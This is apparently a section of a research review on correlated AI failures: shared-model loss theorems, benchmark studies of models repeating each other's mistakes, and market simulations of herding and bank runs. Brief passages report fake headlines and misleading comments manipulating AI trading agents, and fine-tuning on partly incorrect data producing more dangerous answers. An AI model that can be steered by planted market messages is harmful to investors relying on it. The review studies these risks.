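Nagaraj and Lee's theorem that losses from a shared model do not average out also gives the size of what remains. It assumes that every agent suffers a common shock of average size M with probability p, plus separate losses that are independent and average μ. With a very large number of agents, the average loss per agent in the worst periods approaches:

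M × p / (1 − τ) + μ

Here τ sets which periods count as the worst (0.95 means the worst 5%), and the formula holds only if the shock is no more common than those periods. With their values of M = 1, p = 0.03 and μ = 0.15, the average loss is 0.18 overall but 0.75 in the worst 5% of periods. Without the common shock, both averages would be 0.15.

That calculation uses a fixed p, which suits accidents, but an attacker can choose how hard to try. In their illustration, a profit-seeking attacker prefers the shared service to a smaller target once about 36 agents depend on it, while an attacker who mainly wants disruption prefers it once about five do. Stronger security at the provider and a higher chance of punishment both raise these thresholds. If the attacker also tries harder as the potential gain grows, the loss in the worst periods increases with the number of agents, from 0.16 with one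 agent to a maximum of 1.15 with 100.

These values are illustrative, and even the direction of the effects depends on the assumptions. An attacker gains more from a successful attack with each customer the provider adds, while the attack takes no more resources. A provider that spent more on security as it gained customers could offset much of this effect.

Using different models may not be enough either. In another theorem by Nagaraj and Lee, every agent runs on its own model, but the agents' losses still rise together because they follow one another more closely in a crisis. Nagaraj and Lee call it a conjecture that AI agents would behave this way, since no experiment has tested whether they become more deferential under stress.

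### The case for sharing

An operator that turns down a large provider may not find an equally good alternative. A small hospital cannot easily staff a security team through the night or run its software in several data centres, but a large provider can spread the cost of both over thousands of customers. The provider can also notice faults that no single customer would recognise. If a rare error occurs once a year at each of 20 hospitals, each may dismiss it as a one-off, while the provider sees 20 cases.

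One repair to a hosted model can also reach every customer the same day. If 20 operators run separate systems and each has a 90% chance of installing a security fix within a month, the chance that all 20 have done so is 12%, and attackers can look for the ones that haven't.

Sharing also gives smaller operators tools they could not build. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* notes that training a separate model for each task and type of data is expensive, while an insurer that starts with a pretrained model may need far less of its own claims data. It cites a pricing experiment by Blier-Wong and Kusmenko in which a pretrained language model improved on a conventional formula, especially when data was scarce. The Financial Stability Board accepts that a company offering both models and the infrastructure to run them can be more efficient, although this also gives it a lot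 of control over computing power, storage and access.

Each additional provider brings another contract, another set of passwords and more updates to test. It can also add interruptions. If a process has three steps and each relies on a different provider that is down in 1% of weeks, the process is interrupted in about 3% of weeks. Using several providers makes an operator more reliable only if one can take over when another fails.

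The people assessed by a shared model can also benefit. In Peng and Garg's model, an applicant whose shared score is high enough for one employer is acceptable to all of them, so everyone who gets a job gets their first choice, and applicants do better on average than when employers judge separately. Because the number of jobs is fixed, sharing does not increase the number of applicants left out, but it does change which ones. A strong applicant with an unlucky score is rejected everywhere, whereas another employer judging separately would probably have hired them.

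This benefit may not extend to banking. An employer that turns one person down still has a job to fill, but a bank that refuses a customer doesn't have to accept another. If several banks use the same fraud model and it wrongly flags someone, that person could be left without an account and nobody else would gain. Peng and Garg also leave out the possibility that a shared model spreads one bias across a whole market.

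### When each side wins

Sharing a provider can lower each operator's failure rate, but a larger fraction of the failures are then in common. Suppose 20 operators could each run a separate system that fails independently in 1% of weeks. The table shows how low each operator's weekly failure rate must be with a shared provider for sharing to do less harm than separate systems. The last column again counts only the failures beyond three.

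| Fraction of failures in common (β) | Harm in proportion | Harm with the square | Harm only beyond three failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1% | 0.78% | 0.013% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.40% | 0.0026% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.11% | 0.0005% |
| 0.1, if the separate systems have a β of 0.02 | 1% | 0.52% | 0.20% |

If harm adds up, the operators should choose whichever system fails less often. Suppose the shared provider has a β of 0.1 and cuts each operator's failure rate to 0.5%. Expected harm then halves if harm is additive, but rises from 0.24 to 0.30 under the square rule. At a failure rate of 0.3%, sharing is better under the square rule too, with expected harm of 0.18. Sharing is still much worse if harm starts only after the third failure.

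An operator that considers only its own losses will join whenever the shared provider's failure rate is below 1%. Under the square rule with a β of 0.1, joining at any rate between 0.40% and 1% therefore benefits every operator but increases total harm. In the hiring example, the firms themselves are worse off. With infrastructure, the extra harm may fall mostly on patients and customers, and the operators would then have no reason to regret joining.

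The last row matters because separate systems are unlikely to be fully independent. If even 2% of their failures are in common, the shared provider's failure rate can be almost 80 times higher in the last column before sharing becomes worse. Comparing a shared provider with fully independent alternatives therefore makes sharing look more dangerous than it is.

β can also mislead if a provider improves only one kind of reliability. Suppose good engineering cuts separate failures from 0.9% of weeks to 0.2%, but the fault that stops everyone still occurs in 0.1% of weeks. Each operator now fails in 0.3% of weeks instead of the 1% it would have with its own system. But β has risen to a third, and expected harm under the square rule is 0.44, nearly twice the 0.24 from independent systems. Even if the provider eliminated separate failures altogether, sharing would do more harm under that rule unless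 the common fault occurred less than once in about 32 years. If harm only added up, once in two years would be good enough.

A bank that wants help drafting internal reports can therefore ignore β and choose the most reliable provider. Hospitals that rely on one another for spare beds should ask providers how often all customers lose service at once, because average uptime does not measure this.

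## Tests of whether different models make the same mistakes

Researchers test whether different models give the same wrong answers by asking many models the same questions and comparing their errors. A provider's outage record does not contain this information.

### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models using three datasets. Two come from public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests. Hugging Face's covers mostly open-weight models, and Stanford's HELM includes many proprietary ones. For the third, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated some of the same pairs by hand.

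Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. Each HELM question has three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would agree 33% of the time, but the models agreed 60% of the time. For the résumés, they subtracted the human rating from each model's rating and measured how closely these differences correlated between models. The correlation was about 0.65 for typical models from different developers.

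| | Hugging Face | HELM | Résumé ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 | 20 |
| Questions, or résumé and job pairs | 12,032 | 14,042 | 1,800 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 42% | 60% | – |
| Expected from random choice | 13% | 33% | – |
| Effect of having the same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points | no clear effect |
| Effect of having the same architecture | +7.6 points | no data | no data |
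| Effect of both models being one standard deviation more accurate | +5.0 points | +13.5 points | +0.09 in correlation |

The last three rows come from a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. On HELM, the models' accuracy matters much more than whether they share a developer. Two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer about 74% of the time. An operator that buys the two most accurate models available may therefore get two that make the same mistakes.

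Some pairs of models made almost identical mistakes. One of Google's models and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions, and they chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two. A hospital that bought one to double-check the other would have gained almost nothing, and it could not have learned this from a list of its suppliers.

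The researchers also simulated 20 firms that each use a model to rank applicants and interview the top quarter. If all the firms used the same model for the same job, three-quarters of applicants would get no interview anywhere. With 20 different models, about 20% still got none, compared with 0.3% if every firm had picked names at random. Some of those applicants may have suited none of the jobs, so shared mistakes may not explain the whole difference.

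In a second simulation, each firm could hire only one person. The firms made the best hires when they used the newest models from several developers, even though those models' errors overlapped more than those of randomly chosen models. Higher accuracy mattered more than diversity, as it would for operators whose total loss is just the sum of their individual losses.

### Counting the questions where only one model is wrong

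Kim and colleagues' measure leaves out questions that only one of the two models got wrong. Two models could err on almost entirely different questions and still score highly, if they happened to agree on the few they both missed. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure called CAPA that takes every question into account:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

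Chance agreement is how often two models would agree if their errors were independent and every wrong option were equally likely to be chosen. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions with four options. By chance, both would be right on 64% of questions and would share a wrong answer on about 1%, so they would agree on 65%. A similarity score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. If the two models actually agree on 80% of questions, their score is 0.42.

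An older measure, error consistency, uses the same formula but counts any two wrong answers as agreement, whereas CAPA counts them as disagreement if they differ. CAPA also uses the probability that a model assigns to each option instead of only its first choice. If one model assigns an answer 51% probability and another assigns it 49%, CAPA therefore counts the two models as nearly identical, even if their first choices differ.

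Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. On both tests, similarity was higher among the more accurate models. The trend was stronger for models trained to follow instructions. Differences in architecture did not seem to be enough to prevent it.

When an operator uses one model to check another's work, a checker that shares a mistake will mark it as correct. Goel and colleagues had models mark each other's answers and found that a model gave higher marks to models more like itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Kim and colleagues found the same problem.

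### Law, images and estimation

Specialised tests give similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If their errors were independent, 15 models that were each right 75% of the time would reach a correct majority on 98% of questions. For almost every question, at least one of the 15 models chose the right answer, but the votes didn't show which one.

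*Hidden Clones* (2026) covers 17 models that answer questions about images. The average correlation between two models' results was 0.67 within a family of related models and 0.53 between families. The 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent ones, by a calculation somewhat different from the usual one for effective number.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models' rough estimates of unknown quantities. Errors from different models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 estimates provided about as much information as 1.7 independent estimates. Models from the same family did not make clearly more similar errors than other models, so a shared developer does not always predict shared errors.

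### Forecasts of real events

Forecasting is closer to what some operators do, since a power company plans repairs around expected damage and a bank lends according to expected defaults. The simulated prediction market by Begin and colleagues used trivia questions, but it compared copies of one model with different models under the same conditions. Across four families of small models, the average error correlation was 0.68 between two runs of the same model and 0.40 between runs of different models. At the lower correlation, ten forecasters would be worth about 2.2 independent ones instead of 1.4, so using different models helped, but most of the problem remained.

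Copies of a model give different answers only because text generation is partly random, and users can adjust the randomness with a setting called temperature. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 reduced the correlation between copies of a Llama model from 0.85 to 0.54, with little loss of accuracy. An operator that wants repeatable answers will prefer a low temperature, at which its copies are more likely to make the same mistakes.

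Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that people like. In one model family, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. These correlations are between runs of a single model, so they show that the training makes a model more consistent with itself, but not that it makes different developers' models more alike.

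*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, which would make the three worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. The events had already happened, so the models may have seen some of the answers in training. Leaving out the 27% of questions where this seemed likely hardly changed the result.

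The figure of 0.77 is much less striking than it looks. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Subtracting the same outcome from both models' forecasts makes their errors rise and fall together. If the answer to half the questions were yes, two people who each picked a random number between 0 and 1 would have an error correlation of 0.75, even though their guesses were unrelated. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions. A fairer comparison would use individual people's forecasts on the same 568 questions. Kim and colleagues' résumé correlation has a similar weakness, because any quirk in the human rating affects both models' errors.

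Spiro also tested whether the models' errors had passed into human forecasts. For 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, the Metaculus community's forecasts moved slightly towards what the models would later predict. But they were also moving towards the truth, and after Spiro allowed for that, the models had no detectable influence. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it is weak evidence that the models had no influence. Metaculus users are also skilled forecasters, more accurate than any of the three models, and are probably less likely than most people to copy a chatbot.

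Forecasts people made before ChatGPT were too high on roughly the same topics as the models' forecasts. Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. This is tentative because the comparison covered only five topics, but if it is right, staff who review a model's answers may be prone to the same mistakes.

In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same background research on 113 forecasting questions. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 made similar forecasts, while Grok 4 and a specially trained open-weight model differed more. The researchers then searched for the best combination of five forecasts. Excluding Grok 4 lowered the best possible score by about 1.7 points, although it was only the third most accurate model. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1 points, because the other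 could replace it.

In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), the average of seven models' forecasts for 104 football matches was almost no better than a typical single model's forecasts. This is weak evidence that the models share a flaw, because luck decides many matches and good forecasters should give similar odds.

### What counts as too much agreement

The 33% that Kim and colleagues expected from chance on HELM assumes that all three wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. If 75% of wrong answers instead went to one option and the rest were split evenly between the other two, two independent models would choose the same wrong answer 59% of the time when both were wrong. This is almost exactly the 60% that the researchers found.

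Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, develop this objection with the same kinds of data. They are not hostile critics, since Garg co-wrote the study by Kim and colleagues and Raghavan co-wrote the original paper on monoculture in hiring. They use item response theory, a method from exam design that assigns each model an ability and each question a difficulty, then uses these to predict how often each model will be right. They count any agreement beyond the prediction as excess. They apply the method to each answer option separately, so they can also estimate which wrong answers are tempting.

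The models looked strongly correlated when the calculation ignored question difficulty. Accounting for difficulty removed most of the excess correlation on HELM, and some pairs went from strongly positive to slightly negative. The excess also shrank on the Hugging Face data.

But a second experiment showed that the method can miss a real dependence between models. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed to err independently, which is unlikely given how much they probably have in common. The method treats mistakes shared by every model in a sample as a sign of hard questions, so it cannot detect a flaw they all have. Once the researchers added other companies' models, some of which got those questions right, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared.

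Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the data alone how much agreement is too much, and have to decide what the baseline should be allowed to explain. For HELM, they leave open whether the models err independently or are all so similar that the method cannot detect the difference. In the Hugging Face data, they find two clusters of models that correspond more closely to who built the models than to which subjects the models are good at, and they conclude that some monoculture is present.

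Goel and colleagues had judged difficulty a minor factor because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. They asked whether difficulty explained why similarity rises with accuracy, while Jo and colleagues looked at the overall level of similarity, so the two findings are compatible.

Errors in the answer key could also explain the rise with accuracy. If the key is wrong, two good models that both give the true answer will appear to share a mistake. Such cases make up a larger fraction of a model's recorded errors as its real errors become rarer. An audit in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* flagged 5.5% of the answers as possibly wrong, but removing them made little difference. The same check would be worth running on the leaderboard questions, particularly for the most accurate models.

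Comparisons on the same questions are more robust. Question difficulty affects both copies of one model and different models, so it cannot easily explain why Begin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 for copies and only 0.40 for different models. It also cannot easily explain the gap between related and unrelated models in *Hidden Clones*.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) applied a stricter baseline to 38 models and ten sets of questions. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to a given question would match. The models still gave the same wrong answers more often than this baseline predicted, by about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. The baseline accounts for some wrong options being more tempting than others, but it uses each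 model's overall error rate, so some of the excess could come from questions that were hard for every model.

They also looked for a way to predict which models would err together. They compressed pairs of responses to open-ended prompts, because two texts take less space when they share patterns, and adjusted for how often each character appeared. The excess was 0.17 for the pairs most alike on this measure and 0.09 for the least alike. Similarity of meaning was almost no help in predicting shared errors. An operator could run this test without access to a model's inner workings, although nobody has yet shown that choosing models this way makes a system more reliable.

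### Why difficulty still matters to an operator

If two hospitals both misread a patient's referral, it makes no difference to the patient whether their models share a flaw or the letter was hard. The same is true of separately written programs under Eckhardt and Lee's formula. The baseline objection therefore doesn't change the number of shared errors. It mainly affects how they are explained, and therefore how to reduce them. Buying from another developer will not help much if a question is hard for every model.

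"Hard" here also means hard for the models in the sample. A nurse might easily read a letter that every model misreads. In item response theory, that letter counts as difficult, but for the hospital the misreading is a shared weakness of AI models that a manual check could catch.

### From shared answers to joint failures

An operator who knows how often two models agree when both are wrong still needs to know how often both are wrong. Suppose two models each err on 5% of cases and choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both err. They will give the same wrong answer on 0.15% of cases if each errs independently of the other, but on 3%, or 20 times as many, if they always err on the same cases.

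Benchmark questions also differ from an operator's daily work. The Hugging Face questions come from a test designed to be harder than an earlier one, while most payments that a bank screens are routine. Multiple-choice tests also limit the wrong answers a model can give. A model that summarises a patient's notes can make many more kinds of mistake, so two models may be less likely to make the same one, though different mistakes could still delay treatment.

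Benchmarks do not measure whether shared mistakes would cause failures at the same time. Every model in a benchmark answers the same question, whereas 20 banks screen different payments at different times. A blind spot they share could still cause simultaneous harm if someone exploited it deliberately. For example, a fraudster who finds that one bank's model misses a certain kind of payment could immediately try the same kind at the others.

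For these reasons, none of the correlations can be used as a value for β, the fraction of an operator's failures that come from a fault that stops every operator. A correlation of 0.40 across trivia questions does not show whether 20 operators will lose their tools in the same week. It is more useful to a bank deciding whether a second model would catch the first one's mistakes.

### Whether adapted copies keep the base model's flaws

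Most of these tests compare models as their developers released them, but operators may fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own data. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counts about 2,700 published derivatives of four small open-weight models. If fine-tuning removed most of the base model's flaws, operators that shared a base would have fewer errors in common than their shared base would lead one to expect.

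*Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* proposes an experiment to measure how much sharing a model makes insurers' errors move together. Researchers would compare insurers that all use one pretrained model with insurers that use separately trained ones. They would keep the portfolios, claims data, storm scenarios and later calculations the same, so any difference in how closely the errors move together would be the effect of sharing. Each insurer would then fine-tune its model on its own claims, and the researchers would measure again to see how much of the effect remained. Finally, they would work out how the shared errors affected each insurer's reserves and the cover it offered.

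Studies with other aims provide partial evidence. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) compares a model with two fine-tuned versions of it on command-line tasks. Fine-tuning raised the success rate from 69.7% to 75.5%. On the same mix of tasks, one kind of failure rose from 16% in the base model to 23% in one fine-tuned version, but the other kinds stayed within a few points of the base model. All three models checked their own work about equally often, which suggests that the habit came from the base model.

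Gaps in knowledge can be especially persistent. In *Pioneer Agent* (2026), an automated system repeatedly fine-tuned a small Llama model to answer trivia questions from memory and stopped at 48.6% accuracy. It attributed 89% of the remaining failures to facts the model did not know, a problem that more fine-tuning could not fix in a model of that size. Operators' systems that relied on this model's memory would probably share many of the same gaps, although each operator could fill some by connecting the model to reference documents.

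Other faults are easy to remove. In *From Language to Action in Arabic* (2026), the base model usually failed to write a valid instruction when it needed to use another piece of software. Fine-tuning cut this error from 80.7% to 0.76%. The rate of choosing the wrong function rose from 3.3% to 23.6%, perhaps partly because garbled instructions had previously hidden which function the model would have chosen.

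Operators can also inherit flaws through distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate another. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, warns that this can pass on the imitated model's errors and omissions along with its useful behaviour. Two hospitals could then make the same mistakes even if one runs a large hosted model and the other a small local model distilled from it.

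The insurance experiment would measure how much several operators' errors still overlap after each has adapted the same base model. None of these studies measures that, but they suggest that the answer depends on the flaw. An operator's fine-tuning may remove a fault in the format of the model's output, while a missing fact could remain in every operator's version.

Fine-tuning can also add new faults. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025), versions of GPT-4o trained on data that was only 10% incorrect gave significantly more dangerous answers than the original model. If the bad data came from one operator's own records, only that operator would have the resulting faults. They would lower β, but only by adding to that operator's failures.

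## Simulations of markets in which institutions use the same model

Financial institutions can do harm together even if none of their models makes an error that a benchmark test would count. Suppose several funds use models that interpret news in the same way. They may all decide to sell the same bond on the same morning, which pushes its price down. Other funds then sell because they bought the bond with borrowed money or have a rule to sell after a certain loss, and the price falls further. Economists call this a fire sale. It starts like a common-mode failure, because the funds share a way of interpreting news, and continues as a cascade, because each sale reduces the value of the bond for those who still hold it.

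The damage depends on how much selling each price fall sets off. Suppose bad news justifies a fall of 2%, and every fall triggers sales that cause another fall k times as large. The falls then add up to 2% / (1 − k). If k is proportional to the share of investors who respond alike, and is 0.2 when that share is a quarter, the total fall is 2.5% when a quarter respond alike, 3.3% when half do and 10% when all do. According to *Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy* (2026), Meng and Chen (2026) derive a similar result from a fuller model of a market, in which systemic risk rises more than proportionally with the adoption of AI.

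Fire sales can happen without language models. In *Preparing for systemic risks in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, Fauvrelle and Rohár (2025) give the example of the 1987 crash, which "portfolio insurance" programs made worse by selling automatically as prices fell. In a policy note based on a report for the European Systemic Risk Board, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues argue that AI could add to the danger because reliance on a few underlying models could make institutions' reactions more uniform, and because faster reactions would leave less time to stop a process that is going wrong.

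Speed is also central to the argument of the economists Daníelsson and Uthemann, who wrote in 2024 that AI would probably make crises more intense because it responds to shocks so quickly. In a crisis, an institution's best move depends on what it expects others to do. If the others hold, selling at a low price is a needless loss, but if they are about to sell, whoever sells last gets the lowest price. People take time to work out which situation they are in, and often disagree. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) summarises the formal version of the argument, which Daníelsson and Uthemann published in 2025, as follows: AI systems process information better, act faster and rely on common data, so a market can switch more abruptly between calm and crisis. The same speed could presumably end a false alarm sooner, if the models all predicted that everyone else would hold.

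### The Federal Reserve experiment

Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) found in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* that language models follow the crowd less than people do. They repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals and published in 2009. Traders take turns to buy or sell an asset that is worth 50 unless an event has changed its value to 0 or 100. Informed traders see what earlier traders did and get a private hint about the new value, which is right 70% of the time. They herd when they ignore the hint and follow the crowd. Hansen and Lee averaged the results from four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro), all now long out of date.

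In one version of the game, an event is certain and the price already reflects what earlier trades reveal, so acting on the hint is always best. The models acted on it 61% of the time and the professionals 46%, although individual models ranged from 37% to 98%. In the other version, the chance of an event is 15%, so the price adjusts too slowly to earlier trades and an informed trader can sometimes profit by following the crowd. The table shows the results for that version.

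| | Professionals | Models | Models with guidance on maximising profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted on their own hint | 51% | 97% | 19% |
| Followed the crowd | 6% | 0% | 47% |
| Could have profited by following the crowd | 40% | 37% | 82% |

The professionals seldom herded either, so the models removed a fairly small effect. Avoiding herding also cost the models money. In one round, the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 ignored these trades and calculated that the asset was worth 70 with a good hint and 30 with a bad one. With the trades included, the asset was worth 83 even with a bad hint, so buying was right either way.

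When Hansen and Lee gave the models guidance on choosing the most profitable option, the average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 and herding became common. A bank that tunes its trading model for profit therefore has a reason to remove the tendency not to herd, which had made the models look safe. Hansen and Lee do not regard all herding as harmful, because it can help prices reflect scattered information faster, but it can also make prices overshoot.

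The separate hints matter more than any of these percentages. If 32 traders all received the same bad hint and acted on it, all 32 would sell together, but none would be herding by Hansen and Lee's definition. Regulators worry about that situation, and Hansen and Lee say that monoculture is not the focus of their work. In a conference discussion of the paper, Liu pointed out that almost all the information available to an AI is public, so it is unclear what its private information would be. The argument that models herd less because they follow their own information is therefore strongest for institutions that have private information, such as proprietary research.

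Other experiments have had mixed results on whether models trade more calmly than people. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), prices typically stayed near the asset's true value, without the booms and busts that people produce, though the models' final portfolios were more alike than people's. But the models in *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) expected past price movements to continue, as human investors do, and showed the disposition effect, a tendency to sell winning investments too early and keep losing ones. *Machine Spirits* (2026), which used markets of six traders, found large differences between models. A market in which everyone used the same model could therefore be calm or unstable, depending on the model.

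### Raising one model's share of the market

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated a market and varied how many traders used the same model. The market had one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. In each run, some or all of the traders used one model from the Claude or Gemini families, and any others traded at random. The traders using the model saw a roughly accurate estimate of the true value. As their share of the market rose, the price followed the true value more closely.

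The researchers then showed those traders eight comments in every round, all saying that the estimate was 25–30% too high. With these comments, the price was further from the true value when the model's share of traders was larger. In markets with no random traders, the average gap was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders alone. Only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders moved the price in the right direction, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

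The misleading comments also told the traders to use the lower estimate, so the models were partly following an instruction. No human traders were shown the same comments. A bigger problem is that the study compares one model with random traders. Traders using ten different models might have moved the price just as far. A direct test would keep the number of AI traders fixed and vary how many models they used.

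Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between price and true value. The remaining parts were more strongly correlated among more capable models, and sharing a developer made no significant difference. This is some indirect evidence that using several developers' best models would reduce correlated trading less than one might hope. However, the 21 pairs compared come from only seven models. Each model appears in six pairs, so the pairs are not independent and the statistical tests probably overstate the certainty.

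Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, tested models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google. All three sold their whole position after one fake headline. Wang and Saxena then simulated a market in which up to 400 agents made the same kinds of decision. With 400 agents, the headline caused a crash in every run. Dividing the agents among the three models would probably not have helped much, because all three had sold everything.

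The simulation also covered a case without false news or an attacker. When 400 agents used a model that sells as prices fall, a crash the size of the 2010 Flash Crash deepened from 9.2% to 17.3%. This resembles the fire sale regulators fear, because selling as prices fall can be a reasonable precaution for one trader and still worsen the crash for everyone.

### Runs on banks and funds

A bank run resembles a fire sale, since each withdrawal leaves less for those who stay. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) simulates a bank with 15 depositors over 12 rounds. The bank pays withdrawals from its cash and then by selling assets at a discount, but it can survive if enough depositors stay. In a related game, eight lenders decide whether to renew their loans to a borrower whose assets pay out later. Every participant in a simulation used the same model, and nobody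 told the models to cause trouble. The bank still failed in 27 of 35 simulations, and the borrower defaulted in 29 of 35.

| Model that every participant used | Bank survived, out of 5 runs | Borrower repaid, out of 5 runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-sol | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-terra | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 | 3 |
| GLM | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 5 | 0 |
| MiniMax | 2 | 2 |

The bank always survived when all the depositors used DeepSeek, but the borrower always defaulted when all the lenders did. A supervisor who had tested DeepSeek only as a depositor would have badly misjudged how it behaves as a lender. The failure rates are a poor guide to real banks, because Fu and colleagues deliberately set the finances near the point where either outcome was possible. They also did not test mixed groups, so 15 depositors using different models might have run on the bank just as often. Letting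 depositors form coalitions that committed them to leave their money in the bank cut bank failures from 77% to 26%.

Copies of one model do not always make the same choice, however. Anand and colleagues simulated 30 investors deciding whether to withdraw from a fund. An investor who leaves gets 1. When the fund's prospects are moderate, one who stays might get 1.2 if everyone else stays but 0.79 if the other 29 leave, so the best choice depends on what the others do. All 30 investors were copies of DeepSeek R1 with the same instructions and a temperature of zero, the least random setting. They made the same choice when the fund's prospects were very good or very bad. In between, some copies predicted that the rest would stay, while others predicted that the rest would leave or based their choice on the worst case, so only some withdrew.

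The researchers ran the same game with Q-learning, a much simpler algorithm that learns by trial and error. The 30 Q-learning investors learned separately and shared no model, but they either all left or all stayed. When the fund could default, they also learned to leave too readily, because early losses discouraged them from staying again. This is mixed evidence for Daníelsson and Uthemann's argument. AI can push investors towards the same response without a shared foundation model, and investors who do share one may still disagree. But the disagreement among the copies came from tiny numerical differences between runs, which would be unreliable protection against a bank run. It also disappeared when each investor received its own imprecise estimate of the fund's prospects. The copies then formed a common expectation about one another and behaved much as economic theory predicts.

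*Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, 2026) also used language models as depositors, in a scenario based on the 2023 failures of Silicon Valley Bank and First Republic. More social connections between depositors made runs more likely and faster, even when the bank's finances were the same. The models stand in for people, so the study provides evidence about how fear spreads but little about the effect of sharing a model.

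### Two hundred traders with live prices

Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, gave 200 AI traders $100,000 each in pretend money and let them trade at real US market prices for seven trading days in October 2026. Each group of ten used a single model (Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Grok 4.6 or DeepSeek V4 Pro). Some groups could read one another's posts or notes, while one group per model worked in isolation.

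Even when isolated, all ten Opus traders bought shares in the chipmaker TSMC, five of them at the same price in the same second of the market's opening. Five of the ten isolated DeepSeek traders bought TSMC, and only two of the ten isolated Grok traders did. All 30 had the same instructions, tools and market, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap between Opus and Grok. This is the clearest sign in any of these experiments that a shared model can make investors buy the same thing, but it concerns only one stock in one week.

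Communication often made traders' portfolios more similar. Excluding a fund that tracks the whole market, two isolated DeepSeek traders had on average 14% of their money in the same investments, compared with 30–40% in DeepSeek groups that communicated. Among Grok traders, the overlap rose from 8% to 20–44% in groups that used message boards, but only to 11% in a group that shared notes. At least five members of that group wrote that they wanted to avoid crowded stocks or would not copy their peers. Such avoidance may be unusual. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) reports that in the coordination games of *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), models kept making similar choices even when the rules rewarded them for differing, while people made more varied choices.

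Pretend trades do not move prices, so this experiment could not produce a fire sale.

### What the simulations leave out

Small changes to a prompt can change the result. When Hansen and Lee used red for a good hint and green for a bad one, the share of decisions that followed the hint fell from 99% to 51%, and a quarter of all decisions were plain errors. In another test, telling the models to act as a robo-adviser instead of a human cut the share from 90% to 54%. Banks that share a model may therefore behave differently if they write their own prompts, but those that buy the same vendor's product might share the prompt as well.

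The simulated markets are also much simpler than real ones. Most have a single asset, and few include investors who look for bargains after a crash. In Ross and colleagues' simulation, all the AI traders start with the same portfolio, so they run out of cash or shares at similar times whatever model they use, which accounts for some of the similarity in their trades.

In Wang and Saxena's simulation, hard loss limits and an automatic freeze on orders, both outside the model's control, prevented the headline crash and the extra fall in the 2010-sized one. The trading pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks did not start in any of the 300 headline runs. Banks with strict limits may be safer than the simulated traders. But limits can also cause selling. *Agentic Trading* (2026) warns that many stop-losses (orders to sell once a price falls to a set level) could trigger at the same time.

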